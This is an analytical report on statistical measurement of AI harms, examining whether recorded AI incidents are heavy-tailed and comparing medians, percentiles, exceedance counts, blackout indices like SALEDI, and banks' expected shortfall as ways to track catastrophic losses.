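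This was one of the better cases, because OpenAI had published relevant data. Deliberate misuse is harder to measure because attackers don't report their activity and failed attacks often go unnoticed. Mengesha and colleagues couldn't classify the trends for cyberattacks or deepfake scams. They could classify the trend for voice-clone fraud, but only by using the population that fraudsters might target as the denominator. They call this denominator rather weak, because the relevant number is how many people fraudsters actually tried to deceive.

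Incidents are no better as a unit. A search of the AI Incident Database for chatbots that encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, found two entries for 2024, with one case each. It found 12 entries for 2025, covering between 10,014 and 110,025 cases in total, because some entries summarized a pattern across many users. Dividing total harm by the number of entries would give the average harm per topic the press covered.

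Even with perfect data, someone would have to choose what to count as exposure. Suppose a chatbot gives one harmful answer per million messages, and the average conversation grows from 10 messages to 100. The rate per message stays the same, but the rate per conversation rises tenfold. Utilities have a simpler choice because a customer is connected all year.

Some harm doesn't come in separate events. Gomez and colleagues cite emotional dependence on chatbots, which has no clear beginning or end. They suggest borrowing a method from banks, which track fraud losses against a normal level and act when losses exceed it. To do this for chatbots, companies would need to agree on what to measure. OpenAI reports signs of psychosis, mania and suicidal thoughts, while Anthropic reports conversations that might undermine users' judgement. These categories overlap, so nobody can add them together or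 tell which company's users are worse off.

### Areas that do have a unit

These difficulties are worst for AI harm as a whole, and some kinds of harm mostly avoid them. Analysts can count crashes, injuries and miles driven for self-driving cars, dollars lost for fraud, and both dollars lost and records stolen for data breaches. When an AI service goes down, its operator could count the user-minutes lost, which would be essentially the same as customer-minutes. Mengesha and colleagues also list drug side-effect registries and online platforms' transparency reports among the sources that can measure harm directly.

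In each of these areas, the mean, median and 99th percentile have definite meanings. A fraud investigator can add up losses in dollars without having to weigh them against physical injuries. The numbers may still be incomplete or heavily skewed, but utilities have the same problems.

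## Whether recorded AI harms are heavy-tailed

Recorded AI harms include many small cases and a few large ones, but nobody has measured how heavy their tail is. This matters for premise 2 because a list of mostly small incidents could come from either a mildly skewed log-normal distribution or a power law with an infinite mean.

### What severity ratings can show

The largest set of severity ratings comes from MIT's AI Incident Tracker. Giudici and colleagues analysed its June 2026 export, in which 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents (78%) are rated 1 for direct financial harm, near the bottom of the scale, and only 10 (fewer than 1%) are rated 5, the top of the scale.

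These ratings are clearly skewed, but they are compatible with almost any tail, because nobody can calculate a tail slope without knowing how large the losses are. The ratings average about 1.34 and add up to about 2,000 points. If each step on the scale were worth the same amount of money, the ten highest-rated incidents would account for 50 of those points, or 2.5% of the total loss. If each step multiplied the loss by 100, as MIT's dollar bands roughly do, the same ten incidents would account for more than 80%.

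The language model that assigned the ratings was probably judging how serious each incident seemed rather than applying the dollar figures, so the dollar bands may not reveal the incidents' sizes. Taken literally, the ratings would mean that ten AI incidents had each directly cost at least $100 billion, which is hard to believe. They would also imply an unusually shallow slope. Level 2 starts at $10,000 and level 5 at $100 billion, ten million times higher, but the number of incidents falls by a factor of 33 at most, from no more than 332 that reach level 2 to ten that reach level 5. This gives a slope of about 0.2, far below that of any utility's outages. MIT warns that some of the model's ratings may not match expert consensus and that patterns in the data are only indicative.

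The number of people affected is more promising because it is an amount. MIT has a chart of medium- and high-severity incidents that harmed or exposed more than 1,000 people, and of those that harmed or exposed more than 1 million. Comparing the two counts could give a rough slope for the tail. A slope of 1 would mean 1,000 incidents above the lower threshold for each one above the higher, and a slope of 0.7 would mean about 126. But the counts include people who were only exposed to a risk, so a fault in a popular chatbot would count as affecting millions of people even if it hurt only one.

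### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues estimated how much harm each database entry described. For their study of chatbots and self-harm, they used a language model to find relevant entries in the AI Incident Database and give each one a lower and an upper estimate of the number of harmful conversations. By default, the model read only an entry's title, its description and the parties named in it.

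The model found twelve matches for 2025, with a combined harm count of between 10,014 and 110,025. Six of them concern individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Three describe safety tests in which chatbots gave harmful replies. The other three are what the paper calls composite narratives, which summarize a pattern across many users:

- a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI
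- a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts
- an assessment of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote suicide and other harms

The OpenAI statement and the assessment of personas account for almost the entire count. The mean is therefore between about 830 and 9,200 conversations per entry, while the median is probably one or not much more. A log-normal distribution with σ = 3 is already very heavy-tailed, yet its mean is only 90 times its median, so these data, taken at face value, have an extremely heavy tail.

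However, each of the two dominant entries is a document about a great many separate conversations, rather than a single large event like a hurricane. OpenAI had published percentages of its users, which the language model had to convert into a count. The totals look like round guesses, such as 10,000 or 100,000, with a few single cases added. The count also gives a suicide the same weight as a harmful reply in a safety test.

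Data cleaning can remove the heavy tail from such a distribution, as it did with matches from the OECD's monitor. The monitor had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed composite narratives and duplicates, one suicide remained for 2024 and three cases for 2025. The 2025 cases had a total harm count of four, a mean of 1.3 per case.

Mengesha and colleagues' main estimates don't depend on the databases. They estimate that 2.4 million of 4 million conversations were harmful in 2024, and 4 million of 12 million in 2025. They based the harmful share on OpenAI's tests of its own models, assuming that 60% of replies were unsatisfactory until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year. The number of harmful conversations rose even as replies improved because the estimated number of weekly US users grew from 34 million in January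 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.

By these estimates, the twelve entries cover between 0.25% and 2.75% of the harmful conversations in 2025. Most of the 4 million conversations presumably did little lasting damage, and a few may have contributed to a death. But nobody knows how the harm was distributed among them, so even the larger total doesn't show whether the harms are heavy-tailed.

### Where one incident ends

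The harm from these conversations has a heavy tail or none, depending on how somebody divides it into incidents.

| What counts as one incident in 2025 | Incidents | Mean (conversations) | Median | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each harmful conversation | 4 million | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each database entry, using the upper estimates | 12 | 9,200 | About 1 | Tens of thousands |
| All harmful conversations together | 1 | 4 million | 4 million | 4 million |

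The middle row covers only the conversations that the entries describe, but it is the only row with a tail. The tail comes from mixing entries about one person with entries about thousands.

The mean number of victims is also uncertain for mass-produced deepfakes. Mengesha and colleagues found 21 entries for 2025 on investment scams that used them, with between 23 and 970,166 victims in total. The mean could therefore be anywhere from about one victim per entry to about 46,000.

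The FBI has better data on financial losses. In 2025 it received about 4,400 complaints of investment fraud that mentioned AI, with losses of $632 million. That is an average of about $144,000 per victim, or a single loss of $632 million if the whole wave of fraud is counted as one incident. One could also count by criminal gang, by fake video or by the advertisements that carried each video, and each choice would give a different distribution.

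The AI Incident Database sometimes gives a single event its own entry and sometimes groups many events into one. Paeth and colleagues note that a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, has its own entry, while whole Russian disinformation campaigns have one entry each. A US investigation into Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents is also a single entry. The editors sometimes have little choice but to group events, because journalists often merge them into a larger story and leave out the details needed to separate them. The editors have proposed recording repeats as "variants" of a known incident if they have the same cause, involve the same system and do similar harm.

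Grouping harms by cause seems the best rule for anyone worried about catastrophes. If a faulty update to one AI model costs 1,000 businesses money on the same day, their insurer has to pay all the claims at once, whereas claims from 1,000 unrelated failures would be spread over the year. Someone who wants to know what a typical victim suffers should count each victim separately. Ahmad and Dobson fixed a rule for grouping outages before they measured the tail, and a study of AI harm would also have to fix its rule first.

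### Documented losses in money

Financial losses at least have a common unit, and the amounts are public for some AI incidents. The following six well-known incidents are ranked by the size of the loss, converted to US dollars.

| Incident | Documented loss |
|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot misstates the refund policy (tribunal award) | About $600 |
| New York lawyers cite court cases that ChatGPT invented (court fine) | $5,000 |
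| A cloned voice tricks a British energy firm into a bank transfer | $243,000 |
| A deepfake video call tricks an employee of the engineering firm Arup | $26 million |
| Zillow overpays for houses with the help of a pricing algorithm (write-down) | $304 million |
| Australia's Robodebt scheme collects debts that people didn't owe | About $560 million |

The largest loss is almost a million times the smallest, and the two largest losses make up 97% of the total. The mean loss is about $148 million and the median is about $13 million.

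These six cases are famous ones rather than a random sample, and another six could look quite different. The amounts also aren't fully comparable, since they include a fine, two thefts and a write-down. Robodebt used a crude averaging formula that many people wouldn't call AI, and Zillow's loss also reflected the housing market and the company's own decisions.

Robodebt also shows how much the distribution of losses depends on what counts as one incident. According to the Federal Court of Australia, the scheme took about A$751 million from about 381,000 people, or just under A$2,000 each on average. Counting each person as a separate incident would remove the largest loss from the list and lower the median to the size of one person's debt.

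Surveys cover more companies but give less detail. In a survey of 300 decision-makers at large organizations, reported by IT Brief New Zealand, 21% said that their most significant AI-related security incident had cost $1 million or more. This gives only one threshold, and estimating a slope requires at least two. *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic* (Joos, 2026) gives an average cost of $5.33 million for incidents that involved AI and $4.70 million for those that didn't. Both figures are means, and the survey behind them leaves out the largest breaches.

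Nobody appears to have published a distribution fitted to losses from AI incidents. Alfi and Cone (2026), in *Mapping the unknown*, write that nobody knows the true financial impact of such incidents, because there is no consistent way to track and measure them. They propose a template for classifying incidents and their costs at US financial firms but haven't yet tested it with people in the industry.

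Some researchers instead borrow a distribution from a similar domain. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) gives the example of an AI-driven robot that picks goods in a warehouse.

1. Start with a distribution fitted to data from robots without AI.
2. Assume a small probability, ε, that the AI robot fails in an extreme way.
3. Draw the extreme failures from a heavy-tailed distribution with a shape parameter, ξ.
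4. Let experts choose ε and ξ, and revise them as data on the AI robot come in.

The tail slope of the extreme failures is 1 ÷ ξ. An expert who chooses ξ = 0.8 gets a slope of 1.25 and a finite mean, while one who chooses ξ = 1.25 gets a slope of 0.8 and an infinite mean. Choosing ξ by judgment is a reasonable way to plan when there are no data, but it can't support premise 2, because the expert assumes the heavy tail.

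### Losses from cyberattacks and data breaches

Among the types of incident to which researchers have fitted distributions, cyber incidents are the most similar to AI incidents, and most of the fits are very heavy-tailed. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, found that the number of personal identities lost per breach followed a power law with a slope of 0.7 ± 0.1. The slope was the same across types and sizes of organization. A slope this low makes the total number of identities lost accelerate even when the risk is constant, but Maillart and Sornette took the acceleration as a sign that privacy was becoming less secure.

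The tail for money depends on how lost identities convert into financial losses. If the cost of a breach rose with the square root of the number of identities, a slope of 0.7 for identities would become 1.4 for money, and the mean would be finite. Studies of financial losses have nonetheless found similar slopes. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses. For banks' operational losses, such as those from fraud and failed systems, it cites 0.7 to 1.2 across eight lines of business. Six of the eight slopes were below 1, but only two were significantly so.

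*Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) used a commercial collection of 132,126 cyber events from 2008 to 2020. Only 3,792 of them, about 3%, had a known loss and enough information about the company. In every category, the mean loss was well above the median.

| Type of event | Events | Mean loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized contact or disclosure | 1,417 | $3.56 million | $30,000 |
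| Malicious data breach | 719 | $24.94 million | $530,000 |
| Phishing and similar deception | 179 | $8.91 million | $550,000 |
| Extortion | 110 | $630,000 | $10,000 |
| IT configuration errors | 57 | $18.76 million | $820,000 |

For malicious breaches, the mean is 47 times the median. Even if the losses followed a log-normal distribution rather than a power law, that ratio would imply a σ of about 2.8, and the largest 1% of breaches would account for about two thirds of the expected total.

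Malavasi and colleagues estimated slopes mostly below 0.5, which would make the mean infinite. These estimates may be too low because they were calculated for many starting points of the tail. A low starting point includes fairly ordinary losses, which can make a merely skewed distribution look like an extreme power law. *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021) cites studies that fitted less extreme distributions. Some modelled breach sizes as log-normal, and others modelled the largest breaches as a Pareto distribution with an upper limit, which always has a finite mean.

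Some of the tail also comes from mixing victims of very different sizes. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025) covers insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. Claims reached $5 million in 56 of 235 cases (24%) at companies with revenue of $2 billion or more, and in 66 of 8,936 cases (0.7%) at smaller companies. The large companies made fewer than 3% of all these claims but nearly half of those that large. Victims of AI incidents vary even more in size, from a single airline passenger to a national government, so a pooled list would probably have a long tail even if losses within each group didn't.

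The shape of a loss distribution can also change over time. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) reports that the median cyber loss rose from $190,000 to almost $3 million over about 15 years, while the cost of an extreme loss rose only fivefold, to $32 million. The ratio of the extreme loss to the median fell from about 34 to about 11. Cyber losses became larger but less lopsided, unless small losses stopped reaching the public record. The study uses a later version of the data that Malavasi and colleagues used, so the two studies aren't independent.

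Work that groups losses by cause is the most relevant to AI. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find insurance claims that shared a cause, such as the faulty CrowdStrike software update of 2024. They linked more than 5,000 claims to over 150 events, each with at least two victims. Because insurance claims don't record the full economic loss, the researchers measured an event's size by its number of victims, adjusted for how many claims they had from each year. A power law was a plausible fit for these sizes. An event ten times as large was five to seven times less likely, a slope of about 0.7 to 0.85.

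They extrapolated that an event 100 times as large as the biggest from 2020 to 2024 should happen about once in 206 years and cost $100 billion to $250 billion. This estimate goes far beyond what five years of data cover, and it uses victim counts as a proxy for dollar costs. All four billion-dollar events in their data were among the top ten by victims, but one ranked only seventh.

Their results probably apply to AI incidents that are also cyber incidents, such as data breaches, fraud and outages of AI services. The mechanism may apply more widely. The CrowdStrike update harmed thousands of companies at once because they all used the same software, and many companies and individuals now depend on a few AI models. But the slopes don't apply to harms such as wrongful arrests, which usually happen to one person at a time. For AI harm as a whole, premise 2 is plausible but unproven, and its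 best support comes from losses that mostly didn't involve AI.

### Biases in the record

Even a fitted distribution would describe only recorded harm, which is an unrepresentative sample of the harm that occurs. Mengesha and colleagues list six stages between a harm and a public database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognize that AI was involved, make a record and pass it to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit its definition. The chances of getting through each stage multiply. If a dramatic failure has a 90% chance at each stage, it has a 53% chance of reaching the database. An obscure failure with a 50% chance at each stage has less than a 2% chance.

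The AI Incident Database relies on a small group of contributors, 123 of whom, all named, had made 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions by mid-2026. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, counted between 1 and 58 reports for each of 962 incidents and warned that sampling bias heavily affects the database's statistics. The number of reports per incident is also lopsided, but it measures how newsworthy an incident was rather than how much harm it did.

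News coverage can make the tail of AI losses look heavier than it is. Suppose AI losses follow a power law with a slope of 1.2, which has a finite mean, and a loss ten times as large is twice as likely to make the news. Reported losses would then have a slope of about 0.9, so their mean would appear infinite. The distortion fades only for losses so large that journalists would cover all of them.

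Reporting thresholds leave less serious incidents out of the data. US regulators require reports of self-driving crashes only in certain cases, such as when an airbag deploys, a vehicle needs a tow or someone goes to hospital. Thresholds can also be informal. In data that Mengesha and colleagues took from the telecoms company Verizon, 87% and then 96% of the recorded security incidents at large financial firms were confirmed breaches, probably because firms deal with less serious incidents internally.

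Leaving out small cases raises the mean and the median but doesn't necessarily change the slope. For example, Pareto losses with a minimum of $1,000 and a slope of 1.5 have a mean of $3,000. If a regulator records only the losses above $1 million, the recorded mean is $3 million, but the slope is still 1.5. The slope is therefore more reliable than the mean when small cases are missing, provided that the data follow a power law.

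Harm spread across many people is the hardest to account for. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalizes people in certain postcodes until the lender replaces it. Nobody can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and nobody names the pattern. Each person may lose little, but the total loss could exceed that of most incidents in the databases. Recording each such case as one event could make the recorded tail heavier, while recording every affected person separately would add many small losses.

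Fraud is also badly under-reported. Surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organization. If people who lose more are more likely to complain, the FBI's average of $144,000 is too high an estimate for all victims, even though its total of $632 million is too low.

The worst possible AI incidents have almost certainly not happened yet. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so there are only about four years of data on chatbots in wide use, probably too few to include a once-in-a-century catastrophe. Cyber insurers can compare their forecasts with 30 years of large events, although Henderson and colleagues relied on a list of the worst ones that has only 24 entries.

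## What medians and tail measures would show

Premise 4 is that medians and tail measures would correct the distortion. We can test this with an invented data set, because we know in advance what changed from one year to the next.

Suppose three years each have 100 incidents, with all losses measured in the same unit. In year A, 90 incidents each cause a loss of 1, nine each cause a loss of 10 and one causes a loss of 100. Year B is the same except that the largest loss is 10,000. Year C is the same as year A except that the 90 smallest incidents each cause a loss of 2.

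| | Year A | Year B | Year C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 280 | 10,180 | 370 |
| Mean | 2.8 | 101.8 | 3.7 |
| Median | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 95th percentile | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Incidents above 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean of the worst 5% | 28 | 2,008 | 28 |
| Largest incident | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Largest incident's share of the total | 36% | 98% | 27% |

Year B has a catastrophe, and its mean is 36 times higher than year A's, but the two years have the same median and 95th percentile. Replacing the mean with either of those measures would therefore hide the catastrophe.

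In year C the median doubles, so the typical incident is twice as bad, while the mean rises by only a third and most of the tail measures don't change. The median corrects the mean's understatement of how much worse the typical incident became, but critics of averages usually complain about a different distortion.

### The median

The median depends only on the middle of the ranking. In year A, the ten largest incidents cause 68% of the harm, but the median would still be 1 without them.

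Its great advantage is that it needs little data. The table below gives the number of incidents needed for a standard error of about 10%, assuming sizes are log-normal. As before, a larger σ means more skew.

| | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 160 | 630 | 1,400 |
| 95th percentile | 450 | 1,800 | 4,000 |
| 99th percentile | 1,400 | 5,600 | 12,500 |
| Mean | 170 | 5,400 | 810,000 |
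| Mean of the worst 5% | 870 | 12,200 | 970,000 |

Estimating the mean takes about as many incidents as estimating the median when the data are mildly skewed, but almost 600 times as many when they are very skewed. The number needed for the median and the percentiles grows only with the square of σ, because a single huge loss can't pull them upwards.

### High percentiles

A high percentile describes incidents that are bad but not the worst. If the nine incidents of size 10 in year A had been size 50, the 95th percentile would have risen from 10 to 50 while the median stayed at 1.

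A percentile contains no information about how much worse things get beyond it. Choosing a higher percentile helps only if there are enough incidents. The 99th percentile is 10 in both year A and year B, since 99 of the 100 incidents in each year are no larger than that. Under the interpolation that spreadsheets use, it is 10.9 in year A and 109.9 in year B, so the catastrophe does affect it, but no incident in year B was close to that size.

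Percentiles also depend on how many small incidents people record, so better reporting can make the tail look milder even when the harm is the same. Suppose the compilers of year B's report added 100 near misses with no losses. The worst 5% would then be ten incidents instead of five, so their mean would fall by about half, from 2,008 to 1,009, and the 95th percentile would fall from 10 to 1.

### Exceedance counts and curves

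Exceedance counts don't have this problem. Year B has one incident above 1,000 however many near misses are listed. The count is also easy to explain, which matters in a public report.

Like CELID, the utilities' measure of long outages, an exceedance count gives no extra weight to incidents far above the threshold. An incident of size 10,000 and one of size 10 million both add one. If the threshold were 50 instead of 1,000, all three years would have a count of one, and the count would not distinguish the year with the catastrophe from the other two.

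Several thresholds work better than one. MIT charts incidents that harmed or exposed more than 1,000 people separately from those that harmed or exposed more than 1 million. It reports that the number of high-severity incidents exposing more than 1 million people to risk "increased dramatically in 2024".

Counts of rare events vary a lot by chance. If incidents are independent, the standard error is about the square root of the count, so a standard error of 10% requires about 100 incidents above the threshold. A catastrophe that happens once a year on average will not happen at all in about 37% of years. The change from zero in year A to one in year B is therefore weak evidence that the underlying risk rose, even though the harm in year B was far greater.

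An exceedance curve shows the count for every possible threshold. In year A, 100 incidents are larger than any threshold below 1, ten are larger than any threshold from 1 up to 10, and one is larger than any threshold from 10 up to 100. The area under the curve is therefore

100 × 1 + 10 × 9 + 1 × 90 = 280

which is the total harm for the year. In year B the last strip is 9,990 wide instead of 90, and the area is 10,180. Ahmad and Dobson show that this is true in general, so SAIDI is the area under the exceedance curve of a utility's outages.

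The curve is the most informative of these options, because a reader can get the total, the median, any percentile and the largest event from it. But it's a chart rather than a single number, so it may not settle whether this year was worse than last year. If the two years' curves cross, readers have to decide whether they care more about the medium-sized incidents or the large ones.

### The largest event and its share of the total

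The largest event is 100 times as large in year B as in year A, and its share of the total rises from 36% to 98%. This share is the most direct measure of concentration, which a mean doesn't show.

The largest incident's share of the total is a poor measure of whether things are improving. Year C is worse than year A for 90 people and better for nobody, yet the share falls from 36% to 27% because the rest of the total grew.

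Both figures also depend on a single event, so collecting more data doesn't necessarily make them more stable. The largest event's share of the total shrinks towards zero as the record gets longer only if the tail slope is above 1. At a slope of 0.8, the total averages about five times the largest event, whether the record has a thousand incidents or a million.

### Tail slope, ALED and SALEDI

Ahmad and Dobson wanted an index of large blackouts that a utility could calculate from a few years of records, so they took logarithms before averaging.

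- ALED (Average Large Event Duration) = the mean of ln(size ÷ threshold) over all large events
- SALEDI (System Average Large Event Duration Index) = ALED × the number of large events per year

The size of an event is again its own SAIDI, and Ahmad and Dobson choose the threshold as follows.

1. Take a possible threshold and keep only the events at or above it.
2. Fit a power law to those events.
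3. Find the largest gap between the fitted distribution and the actual one.
4. Repeat for other thresholds, and choose the one with the smallest gap.

The utility then keeps the same threshold in later years.

1 ÷ ALED is the Hill estimator, a standard estimate of the tail slope. If sizes follow a power law with slope α, their logarithms follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/α, which is finite even when the mean of the sizes is infinite. The standard deviation of an exponential distribution equals its mean, so the relative standard error of ALED is 1/√n for n large events, and 100 events are enough for an error of 10%. SALEDI needs 200 for the same error, because the number of large events also varies by chance.

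The logarithm steadies the index by muting the largest events. Take 10 as the threshold for a large event in the three-year example. The nine incidents of size 10 contribute nothing, since ln(1) is 0. ALED is 0.23 in year A and 0.69 in year B, so a catastrophe 100 times as large only triples the index. The plain mean of those ten incidents rises from 19 to 1,009. (Ten incidents are far too few for a reliable ALED, but the arithmetic is the same with more.)

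The effect is much stronger in real data, where hundreds of events contribute to the index. The largest event at utility 1 in Ahmad and Dobson's data amounted to 820 minutes per customer, or about 14 hours. That is roughly 7,200 times the threshold, but the logarithm of that ratio is only 8.9. The logarithms for all the large events in the six-year record add up to about 970, so the worst blackout contributes less than 1%. If it had been ten times as large, equivalent to every customer losing power for almost six days, SALEDI over the whole record would have risen by about 0.25%.

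SALEDI measures how often large events happen and how quickly they become rarer as their size increases, and it can show a trend in those long before the total can. But a utility could have the worst blackout in its history and see almost no change in the index, so SALEDI is unsuitable for measuring how much harm was done.

ALED on its own can also miss an improvement. Ahmad and Dobson calculate that cutting the size of every large event by 10% would lower ALED by 0.105 (−ln 0.9), which holds only if the same events stay in the average. With a fixed threshold, the smallest events drop out, and under an exact power law this cancels the reduction. ALED would stay the same, and the improvement would appear only in the number of large events. At a slope of 0.83, SALEDI would fall by about 8%, which is less than its standard error with 200 events.

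Comparisons between utilities are riskier than comparisons over time, because each utility has its own threshold for large events. Ahmad and Dobson describe SALEDI as comparable across utilities of different sizes, and report 111 for utility 2 and 26.7 for utility 5, which is mostly urban. But utility 5's threshold is 14 times as high. If utility 2 used that threshold and its tail kept the same slope, it would have about ten large events a year instead of 74, and its SALEDI would be about 15, which is better than utility 5's. Organizations that report AI incidents would have the same problem unless they agreed on a threshold.

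Because SALEDI is a sum, a utility can split it by cause. Ahmad and Dobson did this with a similar index based on the number of outages in each event. Trees accounted for 45.3 of the 71.5 total, weather for 9.6 and other causes for 16.5. Events caused by weather had by far the heaviest tail, but there were only 29 of them in six years, and the logarithm reduces the weight of the largest. A utility that followed these figures would spend its money on trimming trees, which may well be right for typical large events but not necessarily for preventing the worst one.

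The slope is the only one of these statistics that gives any information about events larger than those on record, but it is easy to get wrong. According to *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, the Hill estimator works well when the tail is close to a perfect power law but can otherwise be misleading. The usual check is to recalculate the slope with different thresholds and look for a range in which it hardly changes. Firefighting costs for wildfires in Alberta have such a range, at a slope of about 0.85, but AT&T share-price data don't.

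The same paper suggests using roughly the largest 1% to 5% of the data. To have 100 events in the tail, a researcher would then need 2,000 to 10,000 incidents with known sizes. MIT's tracker has 1,600 incidents, most of them without a published loss.

### The dispute over the mean of the worst cases

The mean of the worst cases seems to combine the advantages of the other tail measures. It covers only severe incidents but, unlike a percentile or an exceedance count, it depends on how severe they are. In the three-year example, it rises from 28 to 2,008 in the year of the catastrophe. Bank regulators rely on it, but Ahmad and Dobson reject it for blackouts.

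Banks call the mean of the losses beyond a given percentile expected shortfall, and they call the percentile itself value-at-risk. Before the reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis, international rules based the capital a bank had to hold against trading losses on the 99th percentile of those losses. The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) proposed using the mean of the losses beyond the 97.5th percentile instead, on the ground that value-at-risk can't capture "tail risk". The committee, which sets standards for bank supervisors around the world, later adopted the change.

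For losses that follow a bell curve, the two measures are almost identical, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations. They differ when losses beyond the percentile can be very large, as in years A and B. A bank judged by a percentile also has a reason to seek out investments with small risks of enormous losses, since those losses don't count. The economists Danielsson and Zhou consider this the main argument for expected shortfall, which averages the losses beyond the percentile so that a bank can't hide them.

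Otherwise they prefer value-at-risk, because expected shortfall is harder to estimate. They simulated losses from a distribution with fairly heavy tails, similar to those of many share prices, and scaled each measure so that its true value was 100.

| Daily data | 99% interval for value-at-risk | 99% interval for expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 year | 64 to 216 | 48 to 272 |
| 4 years | 76 to 143 | 65 to 187 |

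With one year of data, a bank could easily report half the true figure or double it. This conflicts with the Basel Committee's expectation that the new measure would generally be more stable. Yamai and Yoshiba (2005), in *Value-at-risk versus expected shortfall*, also found that expected shortfall needs a larger sample than value-at-risk for the same accuracy. *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010) describes the difference as typical of heavy-tailed losses and high percentiles.

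Banks also tend to underestimate expected shortfall. Aichele, Cialenco and colleagues (2026), in *Expected shortfall estimation and capital coverage under overlapping scenarios*, studied the usual method, which starts from about 250 daily scenarios. The worst 2.5% is only about six scenarios. Each scenario covers ten days and shares nine of them with the next, so one bad week appears in several scenarios and the sample contains much less information than its size suggests. In tests on market data, this overlap lowered the estimates, leaving banks with too little capital, and heavier tails worsened the underestimate.

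A regulator may not notice such errors for a long time. *On E-Backtesting* (2026) tested how many observations it takes to detect forecasts of expected shortfall and value-at-risk that are too low. Beyond the 99th percentile, detecting even quite large underestimates usually took a large sample, and in the worst case more than 6,000 observations, or about 24 years of trading days.

Regulators have kept expected shortfall despite serious objections. Ahmad and Dobson go further than these objections in their 2025 paper on blackout cost, concluding that value-at-risk remains valid for their outage data but that expected shortfall, which they call conditional value at risk, "cannot be applied".

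Both can be right because the tails are so different. For a power law with slope α, the mean of the losses beyond any percentile is α ÷ (α − 1) times that percentile. This ratio is 1.5 at a slope of 3, which is the slope of Danielsson and Zhou's distribution far out in the tail. It rises to 3 at a slope of 1.5 and to 11 at a slope of 1.1. At a slope of 1 or less, the mean is infinite, although every percentile is finite. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* notes that financial returns typically have a finite mean. Three of the five utilities, however, have slopes below 1.

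The data requirements differ even more. With a slope of 3, about 33 losses beyond the percentile are enough to estimate their mean with a 10% standard error, if the losses are independent. A bank would need a little over five years to collect them, since losses exceed the percentile on only 2.5% of days. Ahmad and Dobson's utilities would need at least 18,000 large events under the power-law fit, even with a limit on the size of a blackout. The utilities have plenty of large events, between 40 and 134 a year, but one event can outweigh all the others.

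Banks can also use data from past crises to estimate their current risk. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* requires a bank to calculate what its current portfolio would lose if markets moved as they did in the bank's worst 12-month period since at least 2007. A utility could do something similar with a computer model of its network, but its outage records only show what happened to the network it had at the time.

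Banks and utilities also use these measures for different purposes. A bank has to set aside money, so it needs an estimate in money, even a rough one, and ALED would be useless for setting that amount. A utility that wants to know whether its network is becoming more resilient needs a figure that doesn't fluctuate for reasons unrelated to the network, so expected shortfall is nearly useless for detecting a trend in blackouts.

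Expected shortfall, the mean of the worst cases, can fail for banks as well as utilities, because banks' losses from fraud and failed systems have much heavier tails than their trading losses. *A multivariate piecing-together approach with an application to operational loss data* (2012) fitted two sets of such losses and got slopes of about 1.22 and 0.98, so expected shortfall existed only for the first. It wouldn't exist for cyber losses either, which have estimated slopes of 0.6 to 0.7. If AI losses resemble these, expected shortfall would be as erratic for AI incidents as it is for blackouts.

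One remedy is to assume a maximum loss. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (2015) shows how to calculate expected shortfall for data that seem to have an infinite mean when losses have an upper limit. The result depends heavily on that limit. Suppose losses start at $1,000 and follow a power law with a slope of 0.8, and an insurer caps each payout. The mean payout for the worst 5% of losses is about $229,000 with a cap of $1 million and about $1.4 million with a cap of $1 billion. The 95th percentile is about $42,000 with either cap.

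Another remedy is to report the median of the worst cases, called median shortfall in the 2012 paper. It is always finite and much steadier than their mean. But the median of the worst 5% is just the 97.5th percentile, so it doesn't reflect how bad the incidents above that point are, the same weakness that made regulators abandon value-at-risk. For example, the median of the five worst incidents is 10 in both year A and year B.

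### When there are only ratings

Most AI incidents have a severity rating but no figure for the amount of harm, so analysts can't calculate the mean of the worst cases, the largest event's share of the total, the tail slope, ALED or SALEDI. They can still use the ratings to find the median, percentiles, exceedance counts and the highest level reached.

The statistics that can still be computed from ratings are also coarser. Suppose each unit in the three-year example is $1,000, and someone rates the losses on MIT's scale, where level 1 is under $10,000, level 2 is $10,000 to $1 million and level 3 is $1 million to $100 million.

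| | Year A | Year B | Year C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at level 1 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Incidents at level 2 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Incidents at level 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Median rating | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean rating | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.10 |

The catastrophe in year B shows up only in the count of level 3 incidents, while the mean rating hardly changes. Losses of $1,000 and $2,000 are both rated level 1, so year C looks identical to year A, and the ratings hide the only change that would show in the median loss.

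In the export that Giudici and colleagues analysed, 78% of incidents have a rating of 1 for direct financial harm, so the median rating may be 1 every year. Even the 75th percentile is 1, and more than 400 incidents would have to move up from level 1 before the median reached 2. For direct environmental damage, only one incident has a rating above 1, so about half of all incidents would have to move up before the median changed.

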